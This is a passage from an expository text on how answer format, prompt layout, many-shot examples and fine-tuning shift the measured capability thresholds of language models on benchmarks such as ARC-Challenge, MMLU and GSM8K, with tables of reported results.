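OLMES is a testing standard from the Allen Institute for AI, which revised it in 2025. To develop it, Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on ten benchmarks in both formats, with five hand-picked examples in each prompt. The table shows accuracy (%) on ARC-Challenge and the MMLU exam questions, with the models ordered by overall performance on the ten benchmarks.

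| Model | ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice | ARC-Challenge, cloze | MMLU, multiple-choice | MMLU, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.1 | 31.4 | 26.5 | 31.1 |
| OLMo-1B | 25.3 | 38.6 | 26.6 | 33.4 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 26.4 | 38.1 | 26.2 | 33.6 |
| Pythia-6.7B | 26.6 | 44.6 | 25.4 | 37.7 |
| RPJ-INCITE-7B | 28.1 | 45.3 | 29.0 | 40.1 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 50.6 | 47.3 | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 27.2 | 46.4 | 28.3 | 40.5 |
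| MPT-7B | 27.9 | 45.7 | 30.0 | 40.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.6 | 54.2 | 46.2 | 44.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 56.2 | 55.8 | 47.6 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 66.9 | 51.2 | 54.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.3 | 57.1 | 66.6 | 51.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.6 | 59.6 | 64.0 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 79.8 | 60.7 |

Eight of the nine weakest models scored close to chance on ARC-Challenge in the multiple-choice format and between 31% and 50% in the cloze format. The two Pythia models give the cleanest estimate of how far the format moves the task threshold. The threshold is above 6.7 billion parameters in the multiple-choice format and at or below 1 billion in the cloze format, a difference of more than 6.7 times within one model family.

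Unreadable answers can't explain the low scores, because the program always compares the probabilities of the same few letters. Gu and colleagues note that weaker models may strongly prefer one letter, such as B, whatever the question. A model that always answers B gets about a quarter of the questions right. Such models lack the skill of matching an answer to its letter, not knowledge of science.

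The cloze format understates the ability of the strongest models. Llama 3 70B missed 6% of ARC-Challenge questions in the multiple-choice format and 31% in the cloze format. Some questions make sense only next to their options, and the cloze format can't properly express an option such as "none of the above". A chart based only on cloze results would therefore show some ability in small models but understate how quickly large models improve.

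Testers almost always give MMLU as a multiple-choice test. The 175-billion-parameter threshold that Wei and colleagues listed for GPT-3 on MMLU may therefore partly reflect the size a model needs to handle answer letters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have also studied this problem by recasting MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag in other formats. However, a cloze score of 31% doesn't prove that a small model knows the material, because models can sometimes beat chance without seeing the question by picking the most plausible answer.

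OLMES records the better of the two scores for each model and benchmark, which slightly inflates every model's results because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high. If both formats suited a model equally well and the errors in the two scores were independent, the expected excess would be about 0.56 standard errors, or 0.8 percentage points for a model that gets half of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions right. The real excess is probably smaller, because both scores come from the same questions, and it is negligible compared with the gaps in the table.

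### Learning to answer by letter

StableLM2-1.6B could use the letters and Falcon-7B could not, so the skill doesn't depend on size alone. Gu and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training and tested it on MMLU at intervals. Its cloze scores were informative early on, while its multiple-choice scores stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens. After that, the multiple-choice scores overtook the cloze scores, which leveled off. The compute used up to that point was about:

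C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs

This is the task threshold for MMLU in the multiple-choice format, for one model and one mix of training data. It doesn't apply even to the model's predecessor, the original OLMo-7B, which has the same number of parameters but scored only 28.3% in that format at the end of its training.

The Allen Institute announced a 24-point improvement on MMLU for the newer version. In the table, the multiple-choice score rises by 26 points between the two versions and the cloze score by only 2. The cloze format has its own limits, but Llama 3 70B reached 60.7% with it, so OLMo-7B-0424 had plenty of room to improve on 42.4%. Most of the announced gain probably came from learning to answer with the option letters.

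Developers who compare training data on small models avoid the multiple-choice format for this reason. *FineWeb2* (2025), a paper on a multilingual training corpus, uses cloze scoring because multiple-choice scores are random early in training. In *Arabic Stable LM*, Alyafeai, Pieler and colleagues (2024) chose cloze scoring for a 1.6-billion-parameter model because the order and lettering of the options can affect multiple-choice scores.

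Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared cloze and multiple-choice formats on 26 models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. Training each model took about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a fourteenth of what OLMo-7B-0424 had used when it began to answer by letter. They preferred formats in which scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. By these criteria, the cloze format was better for the 2-billion-parameter models, while the multiple-choice format became increasingly competitive in three models with at least 7 billion parameters.

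They also describe a hybrid format that lists the options without letters and scores the full text of each. It could show whether small models have trouble with the letters or with seeing several answers at once. Comparing the two usual formats can't separate these difficulties.

An unsuitable format can blur a conclusion or even reverse it. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested how well models choose a correct answer over an invented one after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Storing SmolLM2-1.7B's weights in 4 bits raised its accuracy by 9.8 points with length-corrected cloze scoring but lowered it by 13.6 points in the multiple-choice format. Without the length correction, quantization hardly changed the cloze score.

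### Tasks that suit one format

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the multiple-choice and cloze formats on 22 newer models, both base and instruction-tuned, with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. With no examples in the prompt, the multiple-choice format did better on science, exam and commonsense questions, leading by 36 points on ARC-Challenge. The cloze format did better on tasks that involve continuing a text, leading by 36 points on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible next event in a short scene.

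Small models no longer necessarily struggle to answer with option letters. The base version of Qwen3 0.6B scored 62.8% on ARC-Challenge in the multiple-choice format and 33.7% in the cloze format, whereas the 7-billion-parameter models that Gu and colleagues found near chance did better in the cloze format. Part of the gap comes from the cloze prompt, which in this study was only the question, without the word "Answer:". A base model may well continue such a prompt with something other than an answer. On CommonsenseQA, adding one example to the prompt raised the cloze score of the Qwen3 8B base model from 31% to 71%.

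Examples also changed the picture on HellaSwag. The table shows accuracy (%) for five base models.

| Model | Multiple-choice, 0 examples | Multiple-choice, 1 | Multiple-choice, 10 | Cloze, 0 examples | Cloze, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 29.7 | 43.6 | 42.7 | 50.7 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.1 | 25.5 | 25.7 | 62.7 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 78.5 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.2 | 84.5 | 85.5 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
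| Mistral Small 24B | 25.2 | 74.6 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

With no examples, even the 24-billion-parameter model appears to do no better than guessing. One example raised its score to 74.6%. As with GPT-3's two-digit addition, the model evidently had the ability, but the bare prompt had not made the task clear. Ten examples did not help Llama 3.2 1B in the multiple-choice format, though its cloze score shows that it could identify many of the correct answers. Examples therefore fix the problem with the multiple-choice format only for some models, and Llama 3.1 8B remained far below its cloze score.

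On ARC-Easy, adding ten examples to the prompt lowered Llama 3.2 1B's multiple-choice score from 67.4% to 37.9% but raised its cloze score from 55.0% to 70.0%. The better answer format for this model therefore depends on how many examples the prompt includes.

Lee and colleagues argue that each question has a format that suits it, and that the models' own results are a better guide to that format than human judgment. Choosing formats by human-written rules based on a question's wording lowered accuracy on most tasks, by an average of 17 points on one set of science questions. A classifier trained on the models' own successes raised accuracy on the three text-continuation tasks by an average of 5.7 to 7.4 points, compared with using the better format throughout. Lee and colleagues take these gains as a sign of latent ability.

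The gains may have a simpler cause, because the classifier's input included the position of the right answer. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, Llama 3.2 1B scored 49% in the multiple-choice format, as it would if it always picked the same letter. A classifier that knows the answer could send every question with that letter to the multiple-choice format, where the model can't miss, and all the others to the cloze format, where it gets 76.7% right. The expected accuracy is:

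0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 76.7% ≈ 88.3%

The reported figure is 88.4%. On HellaSwag, which has four options, the same reasoning predicts 72.0%, and the reported figure is 71.8%. This close match suggests that the classifier learned to exploit a fixed preference for one letter rather than to bring out knowledge.

### The same fact in six formats

Comparisons of average scores don't show whether a model that can recall a fact in one format can also recall it in another. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, through the training of Olmo 3 7B. They asked about each fact in six formats, with ten wordings for each format. They counted a fact as retrievable once the model gave the right answer an average probability above 0.6, adjusted for chance, and a format as learned once the model could retrieve a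 quarter of the facts with it.

| Format | Training step at which the model learned it |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 70,000 |
| Filling in a blank | 70,000 |
| Open question | 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 |
| Choosing the incorrect option | 868,000 |
| Judging a statement true or false | after the main pretraining stage |

The model was saved about every 14,000 steps, so the gap between completing a sentence and answering multiple choice is only two saved versions. The delay for the task of choosing the incorrect option is much larger. If each step used the same number of tokens, the model needed about 12 times as much training compute for this task as for completing a sentence, with the same set of facts.

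If a model stored each fact once for all purposes, then once it could retrieve a fact in one format, it could retrieve it in every other format it had learned. In 47.9% of the cases that could test this, the fact was still unavailable in another format. The figure was 50.3% for the 32-billion-parameter version, so greater size did not remove the problem.

Some of these failures may reflect weak knowledge rather than separate storage. Recognizing the right capital among four is easier than recalling it, and facts that first appeared in a recall format carried over to other formats more often. Elhelo and colleagues therefore also looked inside other models. In OLMo 2 7B, they searched for small sets of components that supported one fact in one format. Switching off such a set lowered accuracy on that fact in that format by 29 to 89%, but changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or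 on other facts in the same format, by no more than 8%. A model can thus score low on a fact in one format and still know it in another, at least for well-known facts of this kind.

### Separators, spacing and paraphrases

Much smaller changes can also move scores. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied only features such as spacing, capital letters and the marks between parts of a prompt. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that their largest gap between equivalent layouts was 76 points. It changed only the separator between few-shot examples and found shifts of 30 points.

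These figures are for extreme cases, and the gap between the best and worst layouts can only widen as researchers try more layouts. *PromptPrism* (2025) found no statistically significant effect from changing delimiters, although the order of a prompt's parts did matter. Gu and colleagues tried natural variations in their own prompts, such as "A)" instead of "A." and "Correct answer" instead of "Answer", along with different examples. Averaging over the variations changed no model's score on three benchmarks by more than 1.4 points.

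Their results give little sign that small models are more sensitive to wording. Across the four versions of the prompt, Pythia-1B's scores varied by 0.4 to 2.8 points, depending on the benchmark, and Llama 3 8B's by 0.8 to 2.1. Larger models can also be sensitive to the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which scored as low as 9.4%. In contrast, *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison of plain text and three structured layouts in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to layout than GPT-3.5, though still affected.

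Sensitivity to prompt format is hard to compare across model sizes because it depends on how well a model performs. A model that guesses in every layout will appear stable, as will one that gets everything right. The largest changes in accuracy should appear among models that can do a task but not reliably, and which models those are depends on the task.

Scoring also causes some of the swings. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks in five layouts. Sensitivity differed sharply between models, and accuracy depended strongly on whether the scoring program could extract the answer, as in the GSM8K error that Cheng and colleagues corrected. Cloze and letter scoring avoid this problem, so the format effects in base models are better evidence about the models themselves.

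### Written steps on knowledge questions

Most of these benchmarks test facts and common sense, and in both formats the model answers directly, without written steps. The shift in the ARC-Challenge threshold therefore can't be applied to word problems, where a small model may fail because it can't do the calculation in any format.

Gu and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompts improved the MMLU performance of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B but slightly worsened that of the base version. The two models are the same size, so the scale at which chain-of-thought prompting starts to help on these questions depends partly on tuning.

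Written steps may help with such questions by changing their format. Elhelo and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B by switching off the components that supported a fact in the question's format. Accuracy fell by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30% when it used a chain of thought. Switching off the components for another format lowered direct accuracy by at most 8% and chain-of-thought accuracy by 11 to 31%. The model seems to use its steps partly to recall the fact in a format that works better and then apply it to the question. A gain from chain of thought on a knowledge test can therefore come from better access to facts, without any improvement in reasoning.

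## Prompts with hundreds of examples

Most prompts in the earlier experiments had at most a few dozen examples. Many-shot prompts can have thousands, as many as a small training set. A model that improves with such a prompt may be learning the task from it, so the gain is weaker evidence of latent ability.

### What fits in a context window

A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that OPT and PaLM had the same 2,048-token window as GPT-3.

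Worked solutions fill a context window quickly. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that a worked geometry problem can be about 30 times as long as a labeled question from a bank customer. The bank questions average 27 tokens with their labels, so a worked problem that long takes about 800. GPT-3's window could hold only two such problems, and 128 of them take more than 100,000 tokens.

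Researchers couldn't just give the early models longer prompts, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length and many models had learned only a fixed number of positions. Li and colleagues found that OPT's text predictions deteriorated sharply beyond 2,048 tokens. *Structured Prompting* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) worked around the limit by processing examples in separate groups, then having the model use all the groups at once to answer the test question. By 2024, some models could process 128,000 tokens or more without such workarounds. The thresholds reported in 2022 therefore describe models that nobody had tested with hundreds of worked solutions.

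### Gemini 1.5 Pro and its successor

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of a long-context model. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was given up to thousands of examples, and it did better than with few-shot prompts in both classification and text generation. The reasoning tests were GSM8K, MATH, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On eight of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the model did better with many examples than with a few. However, more examples did not always help.

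In one variant, Agarwal and colleagues had the model write the solutions, sampling several chains of thought for each problem and keeping those that reached the right answer. These examples did better than human-written ones across a wide range of prompt lengths. Another variant listed only questions, and this also worked on some reasoning tasks. Neither variant gives the model a method from outside, so these gains are better evidence of latent ability than gains from human-written solutions.

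The study covered only one model, which Google has since withdrawn. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025) tested its successor. Going from 8 to 400 examples lowered the newer model's score on 100 MATH problems from 86.3% to 82.3% and raised its GSM8K score only from 94.5% to 95.1%. Its GPQA score barely changed with 250 examples. GPT-4.1 didn't gain on these tests either. Honda and colleagues suggest that newer models have already learned this material well enough to need only a few examples.

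### Learning a bank's categories

The largest gains come in classification. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested models with about 7 billion parameters on five datasets, including one that sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of a long-context Llama 2 7B by an average of 36.8 points.

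Ten examples can show at most 10 of the 77 categories, so the longer prompt contained information that the shorter one lacked. Bertsch and colleagues allowed the model to produce only valid labels, so more readable answers can't explain the gain.

The model seems to use the examples largely by looking up ones similar to the test question. With a single example, choosing a similar one instead of a random one raised accuracy on the bank questions by 51.5 points. With 1,500 examples, the advantage was only 4.9 points, presumably because a random set that large usually includes something similar. Bertsch and colleagues also divided the examples into blocks and let them influence one another only within a block. With blocks of 50, the model kept 95% of its performance, so it did not need to combine all the examples into one general rule.

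### More worked solutions

Chung and colleagues tested whether reasoning tasks benefit in the same way. They compared four ordinary models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 14B) with four reasoning models (Qwen3 8B and 14B, QwQ 32B and the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1). Adding examples steadily improved the ordinary models on classification, but its effect on reasoning was unstable and often harmful, even for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The reasoning models generally improved with more worked solutions.

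The table shows accuracy (%) on geometry and number theory problems from MATH and on DetectiveQA, a set of questions about the plots of detective novels. The examples use the solutions that came with each dataset. The first four rows are averages over five orderings of the examples, and the other rows come from one ordering.

| Model | Type | Test | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | Most examples tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
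| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | Geometry | 23.6 | 22.2 | 26.0 | 32.8 (90) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Ordinary | Geometry | 58.4 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 57.4 (90) |
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | Number theory | 83.5 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 86.9 (128) |
| Qwen3 14B | Reasoning | Number theory | 86.3 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 91.2 (128) |
| Qwen3 14B | Reasoning | Geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 (128) |
| Qwen3 14B | Reasoning | DetectiveQA | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 (128) |
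| GPT-5.2 | Reasoning | Geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 (128) |

These figures are less neatly divided than the paper's summary suggests. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model, gained 9 points, though its score varied widely with the order of the examples. Qwen3 14B improved on geometry only when the prompt grew from 64 to 128 examples, and its score on DetectiveQA fell. The two Qwen groups also belong to different generations, so they differ in more than training for reasoning.

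Chung and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode to test whether written reasoning matters. With 128 examples, the 14-billion-parameter model's geometry score fell from 73.1% to 65.8%. They report this comparison only for 128 examples, so thinking may help just as much with 16.

Other studies also found little benefit from longer prompts on reasoning tasks. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, found gains on classification and summarization but no clear trend on reasoning. Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MIR-Bench*, had 15 models infer hidden functions from 4 to 2,048 input-output pairs. For most models, accuracy often stopped rising by 256 examples, well before the prompt filled the context window.

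*From Harm to Help* (2025) found that reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters were less accurate with worked examples than without them, and that the loss grew with each added example. That study used a few long reasoning traces, while the table above starts at 16 shorter solutions. Both results could hold if a few examples disrupt a model's reasoning and a hundred partly restore it.

### Whether the working matters

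Chung and colleagues also ran a many-shot version of the earlier tests with corrupted examples. They kept every geometry question and answer but replaced each solution with the one from the first example. If the Qwen3 models were learning methods from the solutions, most of the gain from extra examples should have disappeared.

| Model | Solutions in the examples | 16 examples | 128 examples | Gain |
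|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Matching | 57.6 | 67.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Same one repeated | 57.6 | 65.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | Matching | 66.2 | 73.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | Same one repeated | 67.0 | 70.6 | 3.6 |

Chung and colleagues see the lower scores at 128 examples as direct evidence that the models absorb procedures. But the 8-billion-parameter model kept 87% of its gain, and the larger model kept about half. The test has 479 problems, so the differences at 128 examples were 6 problems for the smaller model and 12 for the larger. This is consistent with the methods in the prompt making a modest contribution, at least for the larger model, alongside a bigger effect that doesn't depend on relevant working.

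### Choosing and ordering the solutions

Choosing examples that resemble the test question helped with the bank questions but lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. In one case, the test problem involved a right triangle with a line drawn from the right angle to the longest side. The similarity measure picked an example that also involved right triangles, but whose solution relied on the fixed proportions of a right triangle with a 60-degree angle, which don't apply to the test problem.

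The style of the solutions made a larger difference. Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.6% on geometry with 16 of its own solutions as examples, but 23.6% with 16 from the dataset and only 32.8% with 90. The 12-point advantage can't have come from correct answers, because the model's own solutions all had wrong final answers. Unfamiliar solutions may have interfered with reasoning that the model could already do, as with the model-written examples that Pushkin and colleagues gave Mathstral.

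A model's own solutions weren't always the best choice. On number theory, Qwen3 8B did better with 16 or 32 solutions written by Qwen3 14B than with its own, but worse with 64 or 128.

Order matters too. Chung and colleagues found that reordering the examples changed reasoning scores more as prompts grew longer, whereas classification became more stable. They propose arranging the examples so that the subject changes gradually. A separate model turns each example into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and a program looks for a path through the points with short steps and few sharp turns. The angle of each turn is:

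θᵢ = arccos[(vᵢ · vᵢ₊₁) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vᵢ₊₁‖)]

where vᵢ is the step from one example to the next. With 64 examples, this ordering raised GPT-5.2's geometry score from 75.4% to 80.8%. With 128, it raised the score by only 0.2 points. GPT-5.2 did best with 16 well-ordered examples, at 81.2%, so a longer prompt can be worse than a shorter one even for a strong model.

### Replacing 150 examples with a cheat sheet

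Honda and colleagues tested whether a short text could replace a many-shot prompt. They showed GPT-4.1 all the examples for a task and asked it to write a cheat sheet covering the difficult points. At test time, the model saw the sheet and two examples that showed the answer format. The table gives average accuracy on eight BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|
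| 8 examples | 87.1 | 2,334 |
| 8 examples chosen for similarity to the question (best method) | 89.1 | 2,294 |
| 100 or 150 examples | 91.0 | 42,461 |
| Cheat sheet | 90.0 | 2,036 |

The sheet kept about three quarters of the gain from the extra examples with a twentieth of the text. Honda and colleagues chose these tasks because prompts with many examples beat prompts with eight by more than a point in a trial run, so the average gain probably overstates the general benefit of many-shot prompting.

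The sheets show what GPT-4.1 took from the examples. The sheet for a task about recommending a similar film contains advice to match the decade, genre and fame of the films in the question, and a list of 15 titles that are often the right answer. The sheet for questions about causes includes the point that people tend to blame whoever broke a rule. These are facts about the tests and the people who wrote or answered them, and a model could hardly infer all of them from a single question.

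This suggests that the sheets helped by supplying information rather than by exposing an existing ability. The same sheets also helped Gemini 2.0 Flash on most tasks, as expected if the useful content was in the text. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, the sheet included advice to use common sense where the expected answer was "ambiguous". Correcting that advice raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 87.0% to 89.7%.

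However, GPT-4.1 wrote the sheets and may have added knowledge of its own. To use the advice, it also had to know the films and be able to compare them. The sheet seems to give the rules of a particular test to a model that already has most of the skills the test requires.

### Small models with long prompts

Several studies compare models of different sizes, mostly on tasks without written reasoning steps. Li and colleagues trained two long-context models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and tested them with up to 2,000 examples. The smaller model's average accuracy over ten tasks rose from 47.6% with no examples to 53.9% with the best number of examples for each task. The larger model's rose from 49.6% to 57.0%. The smaller model with examples outperformed the larger one without them, although the larger one had used 3.7 times as much training compute. Because the baseline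 had no examples, these results don't show how much of the improvement required a long prompt.

Li and colleagues concluded that larger models benefit more from many examples, while Hao and colleagues found that the gains shrank slightly as models grew from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The two studies used different baselines. Hao and colleagues started from a prompt that already filled the 2,048-token window, and adding examples beyond that typically raised classification scores by 3 to 5 points. On HellaSwag, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 71.9% with 24 examples and 72.1% with 200.

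*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests learning from the prompt more strictly. It replaces the category names in five classification datasets with numbers, so a model has to work out from the examples what each number means. The table shows average accuracy (%) with prompts of about 8,000 and 131,000 tokens, which hold roughly 300 and 5,000 examples.

| Model | Parameters | Shorter prompt | Longer prompt |
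|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8B | 65.6 | 78.7 |
| Phi-3-small | 7B | 67.8 | 79.6 |
| Phi-3-medium | 14B | 62.6 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 71.3 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 71.6 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 7B | 70.8 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 14B | 79.8 | 90.5 |

A model with under 4 billion parameters can evidently learn new labels from thousands of examples. With the longer prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Llama did slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter one. But the smaller Qwen model got much worse, so a long context window doesn't guarantee that a model can use it.

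For reasoning with written steps, there is little evidence from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The study by Chung and colleagues includes three such models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tests models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, but with no more than eight examples. These results can't show whether a hundred worked solutions would lower the task threshold for word problems.

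### A prompt as a training set

A gain from hundreds of examples should generally count as weaker evidence of latent ability than a gain from one instruction, because the examples can carry far more information about the task. Suppose Kojima and colleagues had picked "Let's think step by step" only because it scored best among the 16 wordings they tried. That choice would convey at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A label that picks one of 77 bank categories conveys up to log₂ 77 ≈ 6.3 bits, so 1,000 labels convey up to about 6,300 bits. A model may use only a small part of this information.

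The inference works well for classification with numbered labels, where the model can't determine the right number without the examples, but less well for mathematics. Qwen3 8B kept most of its gain when the solutions in the prompt no longer matched the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B did better with its own wrong solutions than with correct ones from the dataset. In those cases, the correct methods in the prompts contributed little to the gain.

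The number of examples therefore matters less than whether the gain remains when their useful content is removed. If it doesn't, the scale at which the model appears able to do the task depends on the examples as well as the model, and the fairest comparison is with a model fine-tuned on the same examples.

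## Fine-tuning experiments and the size of the shift in training compute

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of a task. Although it changes the weights, it is useful for checking whether a plain prompt understates the model's ability. If a model fails a test with a plain prompt but passes after tuning on a few hundred examples, it probably had most of the ability already. If hundreds of thousands of worked solutions barely help, the low score with the plain prompt was roughly right.

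Results between these extremes are harder to interpret, because fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as expose one the model already has. It helps to know how many examples the model needs and whether they contain the method or only show what an answer looks like.

### A formula for the threshold

Brief tuning can also reveal a threshold before any model has reached it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) used OpenLLaMA, an open series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Snell, Wallace and colleagues tested versions saved at intervals during training, which gave them many levels of ability from three training runs. Like Du and colleagues, they measured scale by pretraining loss, which predicted scores regardless of model size, even after tuning.

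For a fixed amount of tuning data, they described accuracy as a flat line that bends upward:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score of a model that is guessing, and A is the slope after the bend. E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, so it is the task threshold. A higher E means that weaker models can already do the task.

Tuning on more data moved the bend toward weaker models, and the following formula matched the movement well:

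E = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. Substituting this into the first formula gives accuracy as a function of both loss and data:

accuracy = A × max(k × (log D)^α + C − L, 0) + B

Snell and colleagues fitted all five constants at once, giving more weight to the runs with little data. They then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. The resulting E is the predicted threshold for prompting without tuning.

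With invented constants of k = 0.005, α = 2 and C = 1.95, and natural logarithms, the thresholds are:

| Examples | Threshold (pretraining loss) |
|---|---|
| 6, in a prompt | 1.97 |
| 500, for tuning | 2.14 |
| 7,000, for tuning | 2.34 |

A model with a loss of 2.1 would fail this imaginary test when prompted but start to succeed after tuning on 500 examples. Researchers who had only models with losses above 2.0 could therefore find the values in the two lower rows by experiment and calculate the value in the first row.

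The method treats six examples in a prompt as if they were six fine-tuning examples (D = 6). Prompting and fine-tuning may not lie on the same curve, but predictions stayed about as accurate when Snell and colleagues set D to 1 or to twice the number of examples in the prompt.

### How accurate the predictions were

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula only to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance when prompted. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find the true thresholds. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences.

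| Task | Predicted threshold (loss) | Actual threshold (loss) | Error | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 2.3 times |

All four errors are below 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms), the limit for counting a prediction as successful. For the last column, Snell and colleagues removed the most advanced versions of the model one at a time until the predictions failed. On MMLU, for example, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs were enough to predict the threshold, and the first model to cross it was trained with more than four times as many.

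The limit of 0.1 nats is fairly generous. Snell and colleagues list the losses of Meta's Llama 2 models as 1.675 for 13 billion parameters and 1.575 for 34 billion. All the Llama 2 models had the same amount of training data, so 0.1 nats corresponds to a 2.6-fold difference in compute in that series. A prediction could therefore count as successful even if its error were more than half of the fourfold lead the method offers. The actual error on MMLU, 0.041 nats, would correspond to a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5.

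Some predictions also depended heavily on which data went into the fit. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out the last version of the model raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. On GSM8K, one prediction narrowly failed, although the ones before and after it succeeded.

A further weakness of the MMLU result is that the shift reflects practice on questions unusually similar to those used for scoring. MMLU has no ordinary training set, so Snell and colleagues tuned the models on its test questions and scored them on its smaller validation set. The models did not see the validation questions during tuning, but the test questions cover the same 57 subjects in the same style.

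Models can also make small gains after fine-tuning without reasoning. A model that always gives the most common answer in GSM8K's training set gets 2.6% of the test problems right. Snell and colleagues added a term for such gains to the formula so that it would not count them as the start of reasoning.

### Harder tasks

Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which every Llama 2 model scored below 0.2%. Tuning again moved the threshold toward weaker models. The formula predicted that a prompted Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because Meta never trained a Llama 2 model of that size. Its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 falls within the range but had different training data, which alone can move the threshold.

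The OpenLLaMA series shows how much the choice of training data can matter. Its two versions differ mainly in their training text. Snell and colleagues measured both versions' losses on the same outside text. With the same prompt, the loss threshold for MMLU was 2.23 for the first version and 2.32 for the second. Their method correctly predicted which version would have the higher threshold, using only the 3-billion-parameter models.

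*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* (2025) extends the approach to SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in open-source software. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of small models from 5% to as much as 44%. The formula fitted the results closely for Llama 3.1 8B (R² = 0.95) and Qwen3 14B (R² = 0.99; a perfect fit is 1). A close fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a larger model, the test Snell and colleagues used for their original four tasks.

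### What a prompt could not do on MMLU

If brief tuning only exposes an ability, a good enough prompt might do the same. Snell and colleagues tested this on MMLU by comparing prompts with no examples to prompts with five, and found no meaningful difference in the threshold. They also tried prefix tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged but trains a short series of vectors to place in front of the question. These vectors work like a prompt that doesn't have to consist of real words. Prefix tuning improved models that were already past the threshold but didn't move the threshold.

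Very small changes to the weights did move it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts tuning to a simple pattern of changes in each table of weights. At its most restrictive setting, rank 1, the change to a table is:

ΔW = s × b × aᵀ

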